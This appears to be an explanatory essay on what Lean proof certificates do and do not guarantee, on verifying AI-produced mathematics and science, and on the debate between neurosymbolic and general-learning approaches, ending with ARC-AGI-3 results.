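A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what a reader should check before relying on one. The file should contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. Software can check both conditions, and the ten August proofs passed. A person still has to check whether the Lean statement means the same as the conjecture in the title. If it doesn't, Lean gives no warning, and the file proves a true theorem that is not the conjecture.

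Even simple notation can cause this. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore false when formalised with these numbers, since a = 2 and b = 3 is a counterexample. "a − b is never negative" becomes true, although it is false for ordinary subtraction. The kernel handles both statements correctly under Lean's definitions.

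AlphaGeometry's results include a milder case. For a 2004 IMO problem, the system found that one of the given conditions was unnecessary, and Trinh and colleagues present this result as a more general theorem. The original problem requires a proof that a point P lies between B and C. The translated version required only a proof that P is on the line through B and C, and the general proof does not guarantee that P lies between them.

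The risk depends on how many new definitions the formal statement needs. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The paper has 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues point out that its Lean statement has nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Mathlib. A mathematician can compare nine lines with the original claim in minutes. If a field's basic objects are missing from the library, somebody has to define them first, and any of those definitions could be wrong.

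Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the October release, when nobody had yet made this comparison for most of it. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

A paper can also claim more than its certificate covers. In early December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different notion of which functions on it are smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one such counterexample, while the six accompanying papers claim there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but only the papers support the claim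 that there are infinitely many.

A certificate also does not explain why a theorem holds. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen complained that the paper on one of the ten August results introduces its key idea deep in the text, without any sign that it matters. The Lean proof did not help Yuen understand it. OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

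### Fields without a checker

According to Trinh and colleagues, applying AlphaGeometry's method to another field would require an implementation of that field's objects and definitions, a way to generate random starting facts, a symbolic engine, and a procedure for tracing conclusions back to the facts they depend on. Even within mathematics, they expected the first two to be difficult in combinatorics, where formal definitions were still at an early stage of development.

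Verification is harder outside mathematics. OpenAI's announcement of 26 October covered three results, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. According to the headline of a Chinese report, 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026), Lean verified the first two; the headline does not mention the physics result. A proof checker can confirm that a formalised physical theory is mathematically consistent, but only experiments can show that it describes the world.

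Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that compiling a language model's code, running it and testing its parts can filter out bad programs. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so they are weaker than a proof. Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification has to be right, as a theorem statement does.

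In a driving system, a program can check each proposed action against safety rules before the car carries it out, an approach known as shielding. Marra and colleagues point out that its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. The shield can stop the car from driving at a pedestrian the extractor reports, but it cannot detect one the extractor misses. Many other fields have no program that can check a system's output. The closest thing to a checker for MYCIN's prescriptions was a panel of eight specialists.

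### The case for explicit rules

Researchers disagree about whether networks still need explicit rules. The question goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of connectionism, and the psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that they do. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus describes a network trained to copy even binary numbers, which always end in 0. A person shown these examples infers that the output always equals the input. The network failed on odd numbers because its training had never rewarded a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations over variables, which apply to any value. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) extends this argument into a programme for hybrid systems with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

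Artur d'Avila Garcez, one of the inventors of CILP, and Luís Lamb reached a similar position from the engineering side. Their *Neurosymbolic AI: the 3rd wave* (2023) presents the combination of learning and reasoning as the successor to purely symbolic and purely neural AI. With 15 others, they also wrote the RAIL principles, which came out of a seminar of researchers in the field. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, each of which is a scale along which a system can be more neural or more symbolic.

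Chiatti and colleagues use these scales to argue that many leading systems are already neurosymbolic, whether or not their builders use the word. AlphaProof ranks high on assurances because Lean checks its proofs. It ranks lower on interfacing, because people can read the finished proof but the network cannot explain why it tried a particular lemma. (They say that AlphaGeometry writes its proofs in Lean as well, but it uses its own geometry language.)

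Their definition is so broad that the symbolic component can be any computer program, and networks with physical symmetries built into their structure also count. Almost every successful system then supports the thesis, which makes it hard to say what evidence would go against it. Chiatti and colleagues concede that companies have combined networks with ordinary code for a decade without help from neurosymbolic research, and that the lack of formal methods has not kept their products off the market. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an exact check can guarantee that an output satisfies a requirement, while a network on its own cannot.

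### The case for general learning

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then slowed, and methods that could use more computing power, namely search and learning, overtook the hand-built ones. He concludes that researchers should build in only the means of discovering knowledge and let the machine find the knowledge itself.

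AlphaGeometry's results support both Sutton and the defenders of hybrids. The model's learned constructions helped far more than expert-written heuristics, as Sutton would predict. But the algebra component, which people designed, raised the number of problems the engine could solve from 7 to 14. AlphaProof fits Sutton's essay better, since it consists of search and learning on a very large scale. Its exact rules are those of Lean, which specify what counts as a proof but not how to find one. They serve the same purpose as the rules of Go in AlphaZero, which Sutton doesn't object to.

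OpenAI's models are the strongest evidence for general learning. AlphaProof needed experts to translate the problems into Lean and days of computing to win silver in 2024, and a year later a general OpenAI model reached the gold standard without Lean. That model may still have had symbolic help during training. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes a common training method that rewards a model when a program can verify its answer or its intermediate steps. Training with a checker in this way can enable a model to work without one later.

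Kempt and Lavie argue that many tasks do not require symbolic reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and say that behaviour alone can meet this definition. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, tests the steps it has written, and corrects some of its mistakes. They count this as reasoning whether or not the model understands the concepts involved. People also follow procedures they do not fully understand.

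They consider a rival explanation, which they call hidden neurosymbolism, that the written steps describe a symbolic process inside the network. They see little reason to believe that language models have developed such a process, but they leave the question open. The variable-like mechanisms that researchers have found in language models on simple word patterns are some evidence for hidden neurosymbolism.

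Kempt and Lavie also concede much of the other side's case on reliability. They call simulated reasoning brittle because one wrong step affects everything after it and the models lack common sense and grounding. The proofs of 2026 weaken this point for mathematics, where models now sustain arguments over hundreds of pages. But mathematical arguments can be checked exactly, both during training and once they are finished, while Kempt and Lavie's examples of brittleness come from everyday subjects that have no such check.

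### ARC-AGI-3 and programs that write programs

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can discover rules it has not been given, which neither olympiads nor Lean can measure. It consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of each action. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%.

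By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. The rise took eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks cannot pick up unfamiliar rules. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores shows that the software around a network can matter a great deal, but not that this software has to contain explicit rules about the games.

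The same ambiguity affects every system that writes and runs its own code. Chiatti and colleagues count a language model that writes Python and calls an interpreter as a system with explicit symbolic reasoning. They describe agents that infer a function from a few examples, run it, and revise it when a test fails. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus similarly argued that commercial models' gains from running code came from the symbolic side.

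Someone who follows Sutton could accept these facts but regard the code as one more output of the network. The interpreter is a general tool, like a calculator, and contains nothing specific to muffins, traffic lights or puzzles. In NS-VQA and DeepProbLog, a person wrote the operations and rules for each task. Here the network writes them for a single use, so the system's knowledge of the task comes from learning.

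The two sides therefore disagree more about who has to supply the rules than about whether exact computation is useful. Marcus's copying network would have needed a designer to build in the operation "output equals input", while a current model can write that function itself in one line, and running it is still exact symbolic computation. But an interpreter, unlike Lean, will run incorrect programs, and Chiatti and colleagues report that models often choose the wrong tool or misread its result, with errors that carry over into later steps.
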